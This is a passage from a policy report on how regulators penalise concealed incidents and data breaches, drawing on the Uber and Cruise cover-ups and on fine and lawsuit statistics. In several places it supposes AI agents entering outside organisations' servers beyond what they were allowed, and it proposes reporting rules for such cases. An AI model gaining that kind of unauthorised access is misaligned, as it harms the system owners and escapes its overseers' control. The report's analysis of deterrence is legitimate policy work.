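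The FTC withdrew its proposed settlement and negotiated a stricter one, which became final in October 2018 and still contained no fine. The agency could not fine Uber, Mintz explains, because the company had hidden the breach before its first FTC order took effect. Although Uber had misled the FTC during an investigation, the agency could only add conditions. Under the new order, Uber must tell the FTC whenever it has to notify another American government body that someone has accessed consumers' data without permission. If it fails to do so, it could face civil penalties, which at the time were up to $41,484 per violation.

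In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2018), Chopra supported the order but wanted the outside assessments of Uber's privacy programme made public. His colleague Rebecca Slaughter argued that the threat of civil penalties would give firms a stronger reason to keep their promises and invest in security, according to Axios' *Uber reaches settlement with FTC over data security breaches* (2018).

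### The prosecution of Uber's security chief

Prosecutors charged Sullivan personally. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's proceeding, which carries up to five years in prison, and of misprision (concealing a felony committed by someone else), which carries up to three. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, according to Insurance Journal's *Ex-Uber Security Chief Gets No Prison Time for Hack Coverup* (2023). Judge William Orrick instead gave him three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) says the case was probably the first in which a security executive faced criminal charges for mishandling a breach, and that the case divided the profession.

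The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to take the case (*Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan argued that the agreement with the hackers authorised their access after the fact, and that he therefore reasonably believed there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit ruled that permission counts only if the intruder has it at the time of access. It warned that hackers could otherwise steal data and then demand immunity along with the ransom. By the same reasoning, a developer whose AI agent got into another organisation's servers could not make the entry lawful by obtaining consent afterwards.

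Both of Sullivan's convictions depended on circumstances that an agent incident may lack. Obstruction required a pending federal proceeding, which does not exist if no agency has begun to investigate. Misprision required a felony, and there may not be one if nobody intended what the agent did. A developer that kept such an incident quiet might not break any criminal law unless a statute required it to report.

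Uber itself avoided prosecution, though it admitted in July 2022 that it had concealed the breach. *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, lists the new managers' prompt investigation and disclosure among the reasons for not charging the company.

### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The collision is an early case of an autonomous system injuring a person. Cruise's own technology caused the dragging, though not the first impact.

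The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but that part failed to play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA a working copy the same day. It then filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the report had to describe what happened after the crash. Another report on October 11 also left it out. NHTSA's *Consent Order* notes that Cruise first described the dragging in writing on November 3.

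NHTSA therefore had the evidence within a day, which makes this a milder concealment than Uber's. State officials waited longer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from federal investigators. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which authorises driverless taxi services, received the full video on October 19, after asking for it. The commission also accused Cruise of making misleading public comments about their dealings.

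### Three small fines

| Authority | Agreed or approved | Amount | What it penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding the full details for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false record meant to influence a federal investigation |
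| Total | | $2,112,500 | |

Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. In January 2024 the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to that amount and the commission approved it, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. At the same daily rate, Uber would have paid $2.8 million for its 372 days of silence instead of $148 million.

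NHTSA's order also placed Cruise under supervision for at least two years. Cruise had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, cars' known traffic violations and progress against its own safety benchmarks.

The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms within three years. Cruise accepted responsibility. Prosecutors credited the company for hiring an outside law firm to investigate, publishing the findings, and parting with the employees it held responsible.

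None of these fines was for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. Cruise settled with her separately for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports in 2024, which is more than the three fines combined.

### Losing the permit

Cruise's first sanction was also its most costly: on October 24, 2023, 22 days after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits to run cars without drivers. The Drive's *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* attributes the suspension to Cruise's failure to cooperate with the investigation, while Newsday reports that regulators considered the cars a danger to the public. Both reasons probably counted, so the suspension was only partly a punishment for concealment. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

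In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise's three fines together came to less than one day of those expected savings.

It is uncertain how much of the loss the suspension caused. Cruise was losing heavily before the crash, it chose to stop driving in other states, and General Motors might have given up on it anyway. But if the suspension wasted only a tenth of a year's spending at that rate, it cost $100 million, about 47 times the fines.

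When a firm needs a permit to operate, the regulator can withdraw it within weeks, and the firm must then show that it deserves to have it back. Its losses grow every day until it does. Those losses depend on what the business is worth, so no statutory ceiling limits them, and the regulator doesn't have to work out how large a fine would deter the firm.

Most software needs no permit. CrowdStrike kept selling Falcon after the outage, and an American regulator that wanted to stop the sales would generally have had to bring a case and prove that CrowdStrike had broken the law. Likewise, the coalition of states that wanted OpenAI to halt its risky tests could ask it to stop, but OpenAI had no permit for them to suspend.

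However, suspension stops a firm's safe activities along with the dangerous ones, and it can cost the firm far more than the harm the firm caused. It also becomes harder to use as a product spreads. San Francisco could manage without Cruise's taxis, but suspending an AI agent that thousands of businesses rely on could disrupt them much as the CrowdStrike outage did. A regulator that foresees this disruption may hesitate to suspend the agent, and the developer may count on that.

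### Punishing silence without discouraging the search

Uber's hidden breach came out because the company changed its chief executive. A firm deciding whether to disclose an incident has to guess how likely the incident is to come out anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm faces an expected penalty of $10 million if it discloses an incident. If it hides the incident, there is a 25% chance that it is found out and pays the same $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. Hiding it costs 0.25 × ($10 million + the concealment penalty) on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if the concealment penalty exceeds $30 million. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the concealment penalty must exceed $90 million. Cruise's fines were far smaller than either sum. Even Uber's $148 million would have been an expected cost of only $14.8 million to a manager who put the chance of discovery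 at 10%.

Prosecuting individuals changes this calculation, because a security chief wants to avoid prison and a criminal record even when the company expects to lose less by staying silent. But that fear may also make the security chief prefer not to find out too much.

Firms have a similar reason not to look for incidents. Suppose the penalty for an agent incident is $10 million, there is a 20% chance that a developer's records contain one that nobody has noticed, and there is a 10% chance that outsiders would discover such an incident on their own. A developer that searches its records and discloses what it finds faces an expected penalty of 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million. One that never looks faces 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $200,000. Heavier penalties for concealment don't narrow this gap, because a firm that never looked has concealed nothing. They may even widen it in practice,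 because a firm that finds a fault and quietly fixes it would risk those penalties. Developers can also see that California's complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own account of the hacking.

Searching also benefits the firm, mainly by letting it repair a fault before it causes a worse incident. If those benefits only just cover the cost of the search, regulators would have to cut the penalty for self-reported incidents from $10 million to $1 million to remove firms' incentive not to search. That cut would also remove most of the incentive the penalty gives them to prevent incidents. The ICO, by contrast, no longer reduces a fine just because a firm reported promptly.

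A regulator can instead require a company to keep looking for problems, as NHTSA's order did while treating Cruise's past reports leniently. When Cruise reviewed its old crash reports, it found and corrected four others that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed collisions without severe injuries. The order released Cruise from further civil penalties over every report it had filed up to then, provided it paid the $1.5 million and completed the order's term. In return, Cruise had to report the traffic violations it observed its cars committing as well as those for which police had cited them.

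A comparable rule for AI developers could require them to keep records of agents' test runs, review a set share of them and report any case in which an agent entered an outside system. Failing to review the records would then be a violation, so the regulator could be lenient about what developers found in them. The rule would have to specify the share and the reporting deadline, because a duty to search "reasonably" would invite the objection that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD.

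## How often breaches led to penalties, and how large they were

Most organisations that lose people's data pay no penalty. Equifax, British Airways and Uber are well known partly because they did pay. In the two years to March 2026, organisations reported nearly 30,000 breaches to the ICO, which issued at most eight fines over breaches in that time, mostly for breaches from earlier years. Lawsuits in the United States are much more common than fines in Britain, but courts dismiss many of them, and the typical settlement is far smaller than Equifax's.

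### How often people sued

*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) covers more than 230 federal lawsuits over American breaches from 2000 to 2010. About 4% of reported breaches led to a federal lawsuit.

They also found that the odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and six times lower when the firm had offered free credit monitoring. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Starting from a 4% chance of a suit, multiplying the odds by 3.5 gives a chance of about 13%, and dividing them by six gives about 0.7%. Defendants settled 30% more often when the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or a judge had certified the case as a class action.

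The credit monitoring result is only a correlation, so offering monitoring may not itself help a firm. Firms that offer it may also apologise sooner or hire better lawyers. The 4% figure is old and leaves out state court cases and unreported breaches.

In a later study in the *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal*, Kesan and Zhang (2021) found a much higher rate. They examined 24,896 American incidents since 2000 from a commercial database, and 85% had led to lawsuits. They warn that this is not the true rate, because the database's compilers learn of many incidents from court records and are likely to miss those that nobody sued over. Four-fifths of the sample were also privacy violations, such as a hospital sending a health record to the wrong recipient, and most of those affected one person. Of the malicious breaches, which include hacking and stolen devices, 42% had led to lawsuits, a figure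 inflated for the same reason.

The database is more useful for comparing one kind of incident with another. Listed companies generally faced higher odds of a suit than private companies of similar size. Small companies faced higher odds than large ones, although plaintiffs might be expected to prefer defendants with more money. That result may come from how the database was compiled. The press probably ignores a small firm's breach if nobody sues, so the small firms in the database are disproportionately those that were sued.

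Newer counts show far more litigation than in the 2000s. The law firm Duane Morris counted almost 1,500 data breach class actions in the United States in 2024, against about 600 in 2022. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that tracks American breaches, recorded 3,158 breaches in 2024. That is nearly one suit for every two breaches, but the share of breaches that led to a suit was smaller, because lawyers often file many suits over the same breach. Equifax alone faced more than 300. If each breach that reached court drew ten suits on average, about 5% of breaches reached court, compared with about 24% if each drew two. The true share probably lies between these, so the old 4% is best treated as a minimum.

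### What the lawsuits cost

Suits often end without any payment to the plaintiffs. Courts dismissed 49% of the 16,773 resolved cases that Kesan and Zhang examined, including 40% of those over malicious breaches and 60% of class actions of every kind. At least 2,223 of the dismissals involved standing. This rule requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury, and people whose data a hacker has copied often can't yet do so.

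A company that wins a dismissal still has to pay for its legal defence. Kesan and Zhang cite insurance claims from 2015 to 2019 in which large companies spent an average of $1.4 million on legal defence and $2.6 million on settlements. For small and medium-sized companies, the averages were $61,000 and $134,000.

Kesan and Zhang found a recorded amount for 1,393 settlements and court awards:

| Point in the distribution | Amount |
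|---|---|
| Smallest | $1 |
| A quarter of cases were at or below | $9,000 |
| Median | $200,000 |
| Three quarters were at or below | $1.74 million |
| Mean | $4.79 million |
| Largest | $710.7 million |

The mean is 24 times the median because the amounts differ by multiples. A settlement nine times the median is $1.6 million above it, but one that is a ninth of the median is only $178,000 below it, so large cases raise the mean much more than small ones lower it. The largest amount in the sample was a default judgment, not a payment for a breach. Facebook won it against Sanford Wallace, who had not defended the case. Without that judgment, the mean falls to $4.28 million.

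These figures cover about a sixth of the cases that settled or went to trial, because most records include no amount. Amounts are more likely to be public for large class settlements, which need a judge's approval and attract reporters, than for settlements with a single customer, which a firm can reach in private. The true median is therefore probably below $200,000.

Kesan and Zhang also built a statistical model of the costs, which accounts for about half of the variation on a logarithmic scale. In the model, a listed company pays 1.9 times as much as a comparable private one, and a class action costs roughly ten times as much as an individual suit. The number of records has a surprisingly weak effect. For a class action against a small private company over a malicious breach, the model implies

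cost ∝ (number of records)^0.135

A breach of ten times as many records costs only about 36% more, so the cost per record is 86% lower. Multiplying a fixed sum per person by the number of people affected will badly overstate the cost of a very large breach.

Incidents that exposed no data, such as system failures and attacks that knock a website offline, rarely led to lawsuits, but those lawsuits were the most expensive to settle. The sample contains only 139 such payments, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

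### The ICO's fines and the breaches reported to it

The ICO publishes both figures needed to calculate how often breaches led to penalties. According to its *Performance overview*, organisations reported 12,412 breaches in the year to March 2025 and 17,431 in the year to March 2026.

In the first of those years, the ICO issued two GDPR fines, both for breaches. SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25* lists them as £750,000 for the Police Service of Northern Ireland and £3.08 million for Advanced, a health service supplier. *The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ICO issued eight in the second year, worth £32.4 million. Two of the eight were for using children's data unlawfully, £14.47 million for Reddit and £247,590 for MediaLab, the owner of Imgur (ICO, *Objective 1*). That leaves at most six breach fines, worth about £17.7 million.

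| Year to March | Breaches reported | Breach fines | Rate | Total fined | Average per reported breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12,412 | 2 | 0.016% | £3.8m | £308 |
| 2026 | 17,431 | 6 | 0.034% | £17.7m | £1,015 |
| Both | 29,843 | 8 | 0.027% | £21.5m | £721 |

The ICO issued about one fine for every 3,700 breaches reported. The last column shows the expected ICO fine for an organisation that knows only that it has reported a breach. Capita's £14 million fine makes up nearly two thirds of the two-year total of fines, and without it the expected fine would be about £250.

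The rate is similar by calendar year. Slaughter and May found six GDPR fines in 2025 and two in 2024. If breach reports arrived evenly through each financial year, the ICO received about 16,000 in 2025, so the rate of fines to reports was about 0.04%.

Most cases end before a fine is possible. The ICO formally investigated 2% of the breaches reported in the year to March 2026, according to Bishop and colleagues. It closed 91% with informal advice and 7% with no action. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024/25*, puts the share investigated at 3% in the previous year and 6% in the year before that. Over the two years in the table, these percentages imply about 720 investigations, or one fine for every 90 investigations. This ratio is uncertain because Erdos also counts only 43 GDPR investigations in the first year, so the ICO evidently counts investigations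 in more than one way. The overall rate of 0.027% does not depend on that count.

Dividing fines by breach reports gives a weak measure of how often breaches led to penalties. The ICO warned, in a reply to an information request, that its figures cover only breaches that someone discovered and reported. Many reports concern trivial mistakes. A fine also usually comes years after the breach, so the fines in the table mostly belong to breaches from earlier years. The number of reports also depends heavily on the law. When the GDPR made reporting compulsory for many breaches, the yearly total jumped from 3,311 to 13,840, according to ITPro's *Businesses more reliant on ICO as data breach reports explode*. With the same number of fines, the rate would have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level even though the ICO had become no more lenient.

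The rate also differs greatly between countries. Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, notes that Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 GDPR fines in the year the ICO issued two. Those fines cover every kind of GDPR violation, not only data breaches, but a gap that wide must partly reflect policy. Erdos blames the ICO's internal culture and says it has about 1,000 staff, probably more than any other data protection authority. The ICO says its work should be judged by whether organisations change their behaviour and prevent harm, and that the numbers of investigations and fines do not measure this.

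New leadership could quickly change the British penalty rate. The head of the ICO resigned in June 2026, and the government is replacing the office with an Information Commission run by a board.

### American regulators

The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Healthcare organisations must report breaches to it, and it counts those affecting 500 or more people separately. That separate count leaves out many of the trivial mistakes included in the ICO's total.

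The office received 626 reports of these larger breaches in 2022, according to JD Supra. Three of the office's compliance reviews ended in payments that year, totalling $2,425,640, according to The Salus Group. That is a payment for 0.5% of breaches, or an average of about $3,900 per breach. In 2021 the office collected more than twice as much from such reviews, $5,125,000, although there were slightly fewer breaches. Because so few reviews end in payments each year, a single case can double the total.

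Payments have since become more frequent and smaller. HIPAA Journal's *OCR Fines Four Regulated Entities for HIPAA Violations* (2026) counted six by late April 2026, worth $1,278,000 in all. At that pace the office would collect about 18 payments in the year. That would be about 2.4% of the 742 large breaches in 2024, the latest yearly total given in HIPAA Journal's *OCR Reports to Congress on HIPAA Compliance and Data Breaches in 2024*. The average payment fell from $809,000 in 2022 to $213,000 in early 2026. One reason for the higher pace may be a campaign against organisations that never properly assessed the risks to their patients' data. A missing risk assessment is easy to prove, like a missed reporting deadline.

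The office's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* counts 663 health breaches that occurred in 2024, while the 742 are reports the office received that year. Its public list also runs four to five months behind, according to Medcurity's *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026). One or two extra payments would change the rate more than either the counting method or the delay does.

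The FTC's rate is harder to measure because most firms have no duty to report breaches to it. The agency brought roughly 90 data security cases in the two decades to 2023, or four or five a year. At that pace, it would bring about one case for every 700 of the 3,158 breaches publicly known in 2024. Most of its cases ended in orders without a fine, for the same legal reasons that Uber and Marriott were not fined, so the share of breaches that lead to an FTC fine is well below 0.1%.

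### Which breaches lead to penalties

The rate for all breaches is a poor guide to how often large ones led to fines. At least four of the ICO's eight breach fines followed incidents that affected about 80,000 people or more: those at Advanced, Capita, LastPass and the genetic testing company 23andMe. It is unclear how many of the 29,843 reports concerned breaches of that size. If 1% did, the rate for large breaches was about 1.3%, some 50 times the overall rate. If 0.1% did, it was about 13%.

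The number of people affected matters less in the American lawsuits. Kesan and Zhang compared malicious breaches of 12 records with ones of about 22,000. In their model, the odds of a suit after the larger breach were 13% higher for a small private company and 2.2 times as high for a large listed one.

A breach of sensitive data can lead to a penalty even when it affects few people. The ICO fined DPP Law, a British law firm, £60,000 after it lost data on only 791 people. The files included legal advice and details of court proceedings. Slaughter and May found that the data in the ICO's 2025 breach cases included genetic profiles, patients' records and instructions for entering the homes of people receiving care. In each case the ICO stressed the potential harm, whether or not any had occurred.

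The raw figures in Kesan and Zhang's sample show the same pattern. Lawsuits followed 88% of incidents that involved sensitive personal information and 9% of those that did not. Controlling for the type of incident and company removes much of this gap. The remaining effect is large only for big private companies, and among small listed companies, incidents involving sensitive information were less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

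A firm's size affects the amount of a penalty more clearly than the chance of getting one. The ICO's formula starts from turnover, and Slaughter and May note that the ICO expects more from well-resourced firms whose main business involves sensitive data. The ICO treated this as an aggravating factor for Capita, Advanced and 23andMe. It has also fined small organisations, including DPP Law and Birthlink, a Scottish charity that was fined £18,000 for destroying irreplaceable records about people's birth families.

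Some very serious breaches bring no penalty. In 2022 a British government spreadsheet exposed almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban takeover. Erdos reports that the leak put up to 100,000 people, including relatives, at risk of grave harm. The ICO took no formal action. Its policy since 2022 has been to impose lower fines on public bodies, so the case is a poor guide to how it would treat a company.

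### How large the fines were

The ICO's six GDPR fines in 2025 ranged from £18,000 to £14 million, with a median of £1.8 million and a mean of £3.4 million. Capita's £14 million fine made up about two thirds of the total. In 2023, a single fine made up an even larger share. SecurityBrief UK (2026) reports a security company's count of 22 ICO penalties that year, including some for nuisance marketing, worth nearly £15 million in total. TikTok's fine for misusing children's data was £12.7 million, and the other 21 penalties averaged a little over £100,000.

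A decade earlier, the ICO fined about as often, but the total was far lower because no fine was on that scale. It issued 20 fines worth £2.61 million in 2012–13, an average of £130,500, according to ITPro's *Drop in data breach fines despite uptick in security leaks*.

The largest breach fines come from several countries. Ireland fined Meta €251 million in December 2024, far more than the ICO has fined any organisation for a breach. In August 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) after hackers took data on about 23 million subscribers. It was the commission's highest fine until then. In January 2026 France's regulator fined two related telecoms companies, Free Mobile and Free, a combined €42 million over a breach affecting about 24 million customer contracts.

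The table sets these beside the earlier cases, in order of the number of people, records or accounts affected.

| Who paid | Number affected | Amount for each | Share of yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPP Law | 791 | £76 | not calculated |
| Advanced | 79,000 | £39 | not calculated |
| Four US healthcare organisations, 2026 | 427,000 | $2.73 | not calculated |
| British Airways | 430,000 | £47 | 0.16% |
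| LastPass | 1.6 million | 77p | 0.14% |
| Capita | 6.66 million | £2.10 | 0.58% |
| MMG Fusion | 15 million | under 1 cent | not calculated |
| SK Telecom | 23 million | $4.20 | 0.75% |
| Free Mobile and Free | 24 million | €1.75 | not calculated |
| Meta (Ireland's breach fine) | 29 million | €8.70 | 0.2% |
| Marriott (ICO fine) | 30 million | 61p | 0.12% |
| Equifax | 147 million | $3.91 | 16.9% |

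Fines per person affected generally fall as breaches get larger. Every fine in the table for a breach affecting more than a million people came to less than €9 per person, while three of the four fines for smaller breaches came to £39 or more per person.

MMG Fusion, an American software company, is the extreme case, having paid less than a cent for each person affected by its breach. HHS (2026) announced the settlement in March, over a breach affecting 15 million people. By HIPAA Journal's figures, the six health penalties by late April totalled $1,278,000. Four of them, against other organisations, made up $1,165,000 of that, so MMG Fusion paid at most $113,000.

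Turnover is a more consistent guide to the size of a penalty than the number of people affected. When a single regulator fined a large firm, the fine was 0.12% to 0.75% of turnover, with a median of about 0.2%. Equifax paid a far higher share because several American enforcers acted together and the total includes compensation for consumers.

All these percentages cover only firms that paid something, and they are based on final amounts, which are usually well below the amounts first sought. The ICO proposed to fine 23andMe £4.59 million and eventually fined it £2.31 million, 50% of the proposed amount. Adding that case to the five British cases compared earlier raises the median final fine from 31% to 38% of the proposed fine.

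### Delay and collection

Firms usually pay about two years after discovering a breach. South Korea fined SK Telecom within about four months, and France fined Free after about 15. Penalties took 22 months for Uber, almost 24 for Equifax, 25 for British Airways and Marriott, and 31 for Capita. Ireland took six years to fine Meta. Most of these cases are famous, and they may take longer than ordinary ones because the firms can afford to contest them.

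Delay makes a penalty cheaper for the firm. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $10 million fine due in two years costs $8.3 million in today's money. Managers may care even less about the fine, since some of those responsible will have left by the time the firm pays.

Regulators also don't collect a fine until any appeal ends. The ICO imposed £4.4 million of fines in the year to March 2025 but had around £25 million still to collect, mostly from cases under appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Data, decisions and a new direction* (2025). The following year it imposed £33.8 million, of which £18.3 million was still under appeal when it published its annual report, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026).

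At least 78% of the £17.7 million in breach fines was final, largely because Capita had settled and given up its right to appeal. Fines other than Capita's and Reddit's came to only about £5.4 million that year, so the £18.3 million under appeal must include Reddit's £14.47 million. That leaves no more than £3.8 million of breach fines under appeal.

### Figures for a forecast

The expected penalty is the rate multiplied by the mean amount rather than the median, because rare large penalties account for most of the money. The median better indicates what a firm would probably pay if it had to pay something. The rates below count different kinds of breaches, so adding them together requires care.

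| Quantity | Estimate | Period and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ICO fine, any reported breach | 0.03% | Two years to March 2026; many reports are trivial |
| ICO fine, breach affecting 80,000 or more people | 1% to 13% | Same years; the number of such breaches is assumed |
| US health penalty, breach affecting 500 or more people | 0.5% to 2.4% | 2022 and early 2026; very few penalties |
| FTC case, any publicly known breach | about 0.1% | Two decades of cases against 2024 breaches; most cases brought no fine |
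| US federal lawsuit, any reported breach | 4% | 2000 to 2010; probably too low today |
| US class action, any publicly known breach | 5% to 24% | 2024; the number of suits per breach is assumed |
| Dismissal of a US suit over a malicious breach | 40% | 2000 to 2018 |
| US settlement or award | median $200,000, mean $4.8 million | 2000 to 2018; most amounts unknown |
| ICO GDPR fine | median £1.8 million, mean £3.4 million | 2025; six fines |
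| One regulator's fine on a large firm, as share of turnover | 0.12% to 0.75% | 2020 to 2025; six well-known cases |
| Final ICO fine as share of the proposed fine | median 38% | 2020 to 2025; six cases, excluding dropped proposals |
| Time from discovery to penalty | about two years | Eight well-known cases, ranging from four months to six years |
| Value of ICO breach fines no longer open to appeal | at least 78% | Year to March 2026; mostly one fine |

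## Whether penalties changed what firms spend on security

A firm that spends more on security after a breach may be reacting to the breach itself, to the publicity from having to disclose it, or to a fine. Firms that have never had a breach may also spend more because they fear a fine. A regulator controls only some of these causes. Separating them requires comparisons across many firms, because one company's accounts, such as Equifax's, do not show which cause raised its spending.

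| What might change spending | Firms it affects | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The breach itself | Breached firms | Breached firms and similar firms without a breach |
| A duty to disclose breaches | All firms that hold personal data | Firms covered by a disclosure law and firms outside it |
| A fine | The fined firm | Fined firms and breached firms that escaped a fine |
| The threat of fines | Every firm the regulator could fine | Firms under strict enforcement and firms under mild enforcement |

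The threat of a fine matters more than the fine itself, because so few firms pay one. The ICO issued about one fine for every 3,700 breaches reported to it. If each fine changed only the firm that paid it, fines would do almost nothing for security in general.

### What firms do after a breach

In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched a public list of American breaches with firms' online job adverts. They compared how adverts changed after a breach with how they changed over the same period at firms that had not had one. Breached firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise a security job, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Breaches of paper records had no such effect, which suggests that firms were responding to weaknesses in their computers and not just to bad news.

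Breached firms also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff. Bana and colleagues call this hiring "symbolic" because it deals with the aftermath and does not fix the weakness. The term is a little harsh, since a firm that must notify thousands of people does need legal help. But the hiring shows that a breach pushes firms towards legal and public relations work as well as better security.

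When a breach set off a surge of Google searches and news stories, firms shifted their hiring towards security. Most breaches attract little attention, so most firms felt little of this public pressure. The firms in the sample had announced their breaches, usually because state law required it, so the two-point rise combines the effect of a breach with the effect of disclosing it.

Some firms respond to the risk of a breach by saving cash to help them survive one, instead of fixing the security weaknesses that could lead to it. In *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, Boasiako and Keefe (2021) found that American firms held more cash after their states passed disclosure laws. Firms that suffered a breach also held more cash, and they borrowed and invested less.

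In British government surveys from 2018 to 2020, organisations whose worst breach had been expensive were more likely to say they had raised security spending afterwards. A fine adds to the cost of a breach, so this is indirect evidence that fines could have the same effect.

### Whether customers punish a firm that discloses

Supporters of disclosure laws expect that customers will leave a firm that admits to a breach, and that firms will be more careful to avoid losing them. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) examined whether Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, lost customers after a breach. Thieves had collected 56 million of its customers' card numbers over several months before a journalist revealed the theft in September 2014.

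The breach affected the whole chain, so Hydari and colleagues had no unaffected stores to use as a comparison. Instead, they compared the 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles with the 114 that did not. Angry customers could switch easily only at the stores near a Lowe's, so those stores should have lost more sales. But 20 weeks of debit card records from one large bank showed no greater loss at those stores.

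The result is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The margin of error for sales at the stores near a Lowe's runs from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The range for the number of visits is narrower, from about 5% fewer to 7% more. A mass boycott therefore looks unlikely, but a small loss is possible. The method would also miss any drop in spending that was equal at both groups of stores.

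Investors react only a little more than customers do. Bana and colleagues cite a review by Richardson, Smith and Watson, which found that a breach typically lowers a listed company's share value by about 0.3%, and only briefly. A few catastrophic breaches cost much more. If neither customers nor investors usually punish a breached firm, regulators and courts have to supply most of the incentive to spend on security.

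### Disclosure laws and outdated software

California passed the first American disclosure law in 2002, and every other state had followed by 2018. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured whether California's law made firms keep their web servers up to date. A web server, the program that delivers a site's pages, usually sends its name and version to visitors, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores copies of websites, had been saving this information for years. Murciano-Goroff used it to work out the age of the server software at 213,810 American firms.

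He measured the law's effect using only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes. A restaurant in Ohio was unlikely to hold Californians' data, so the law should not have affected it. Before the law, software at Californian firms and at firms elsewhere had been ageing at similar rates. Afterwards, the Californian firms' software was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, or about ten days on average.

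The improvement was small. Murciano-Goroff also found that firms with older software were more likely to be hacked. In one example, a health business with a busy website had a yearly risk of a hack of about 1.0% if its software was a month old and 1.4% if it was a year old. The same relationship implies that software 2.8% newer would cut the odds of a hack by only about 0.5%. This estimate assumes that old software causes hacks, but it may just be a sign of a careless firm.

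Disclosure laws may have affected other precautions more than server updates. Murciano-Goroff cites Miller and Tucker's finding that hospitals encrypted more patient data in states with disclosure laws. Many of those laws exempt a firm from notifying anyone if the stolen data was encrypted, which gives firms a specific reason to encrypt. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that firms became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment after the laws, and that shareholders came to regard the firms as less risky.

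### What a fine does to the firm that pays it

The effect of penalties on security spending is the hardest to measure. Regulators fine the firms with the worst failures, and those firms have the most to repair even without a fine. A fair comparison would need pairs of firms that had equally bad breaches, with only one firm in each pair fined. Such pairs are rare because there are so few fines. The evidence on later spending comes mainly from individual firms such as Equifax and Meta, whose $8 billion privacy programme followed its 2019 order.

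The evidence on share prices is better. Research by Ford and colleagues, cited in *GDPR: Is It Worth It?* (2024), found that share prices fell by about 1% in the three days after a GDPR fine, which usually cost shareholders far more than the fine itself. A 1% fall would take £10 million off the value of a £1 billion company, over five times the ICO's median fine in 2025. However, researchers dispute whether such falls last, and Facebook's shares rose on the news of its $5 billion penalty.

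If the falls in share price last, a listed firm loses more than the penalties alone. Such falls would add nothing to a private company's losses, and several leading AI developers have been private for most of their history.

### British job adverts and the threat of fines

The most direct evidence on the threat of fines comes from Britain, where Koutroumpis and colleagues studied two changes in the law. In 2015 the government made some fines easier to impose by no longer requiring the ICO to prove "substantial damage and distress". In 2018 the GDPR replaced the £500,000 limit on fines with much higher maximums.

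Every firm in Britain faced the new rules at the same time, so the researchers had to identify which firms had most reason to worry. They collected 5,783 cases from 2012 to mid-2018 in which the ICO had acted against a business, and counted the firms involved in each industry. They classed the quarter of industries with the most such firms as highly exposed. Finance and property had many highly exposed industries, and manufacturing had few.

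They then counted how many online job adverts listed at least one of 87 security skills, such as network security or malware analysis. The adverts they searched covered most British vacancies and numbered six to nine million a year. Adverts show which skills a firm wants to hire for and, unlike security budgets, are public.

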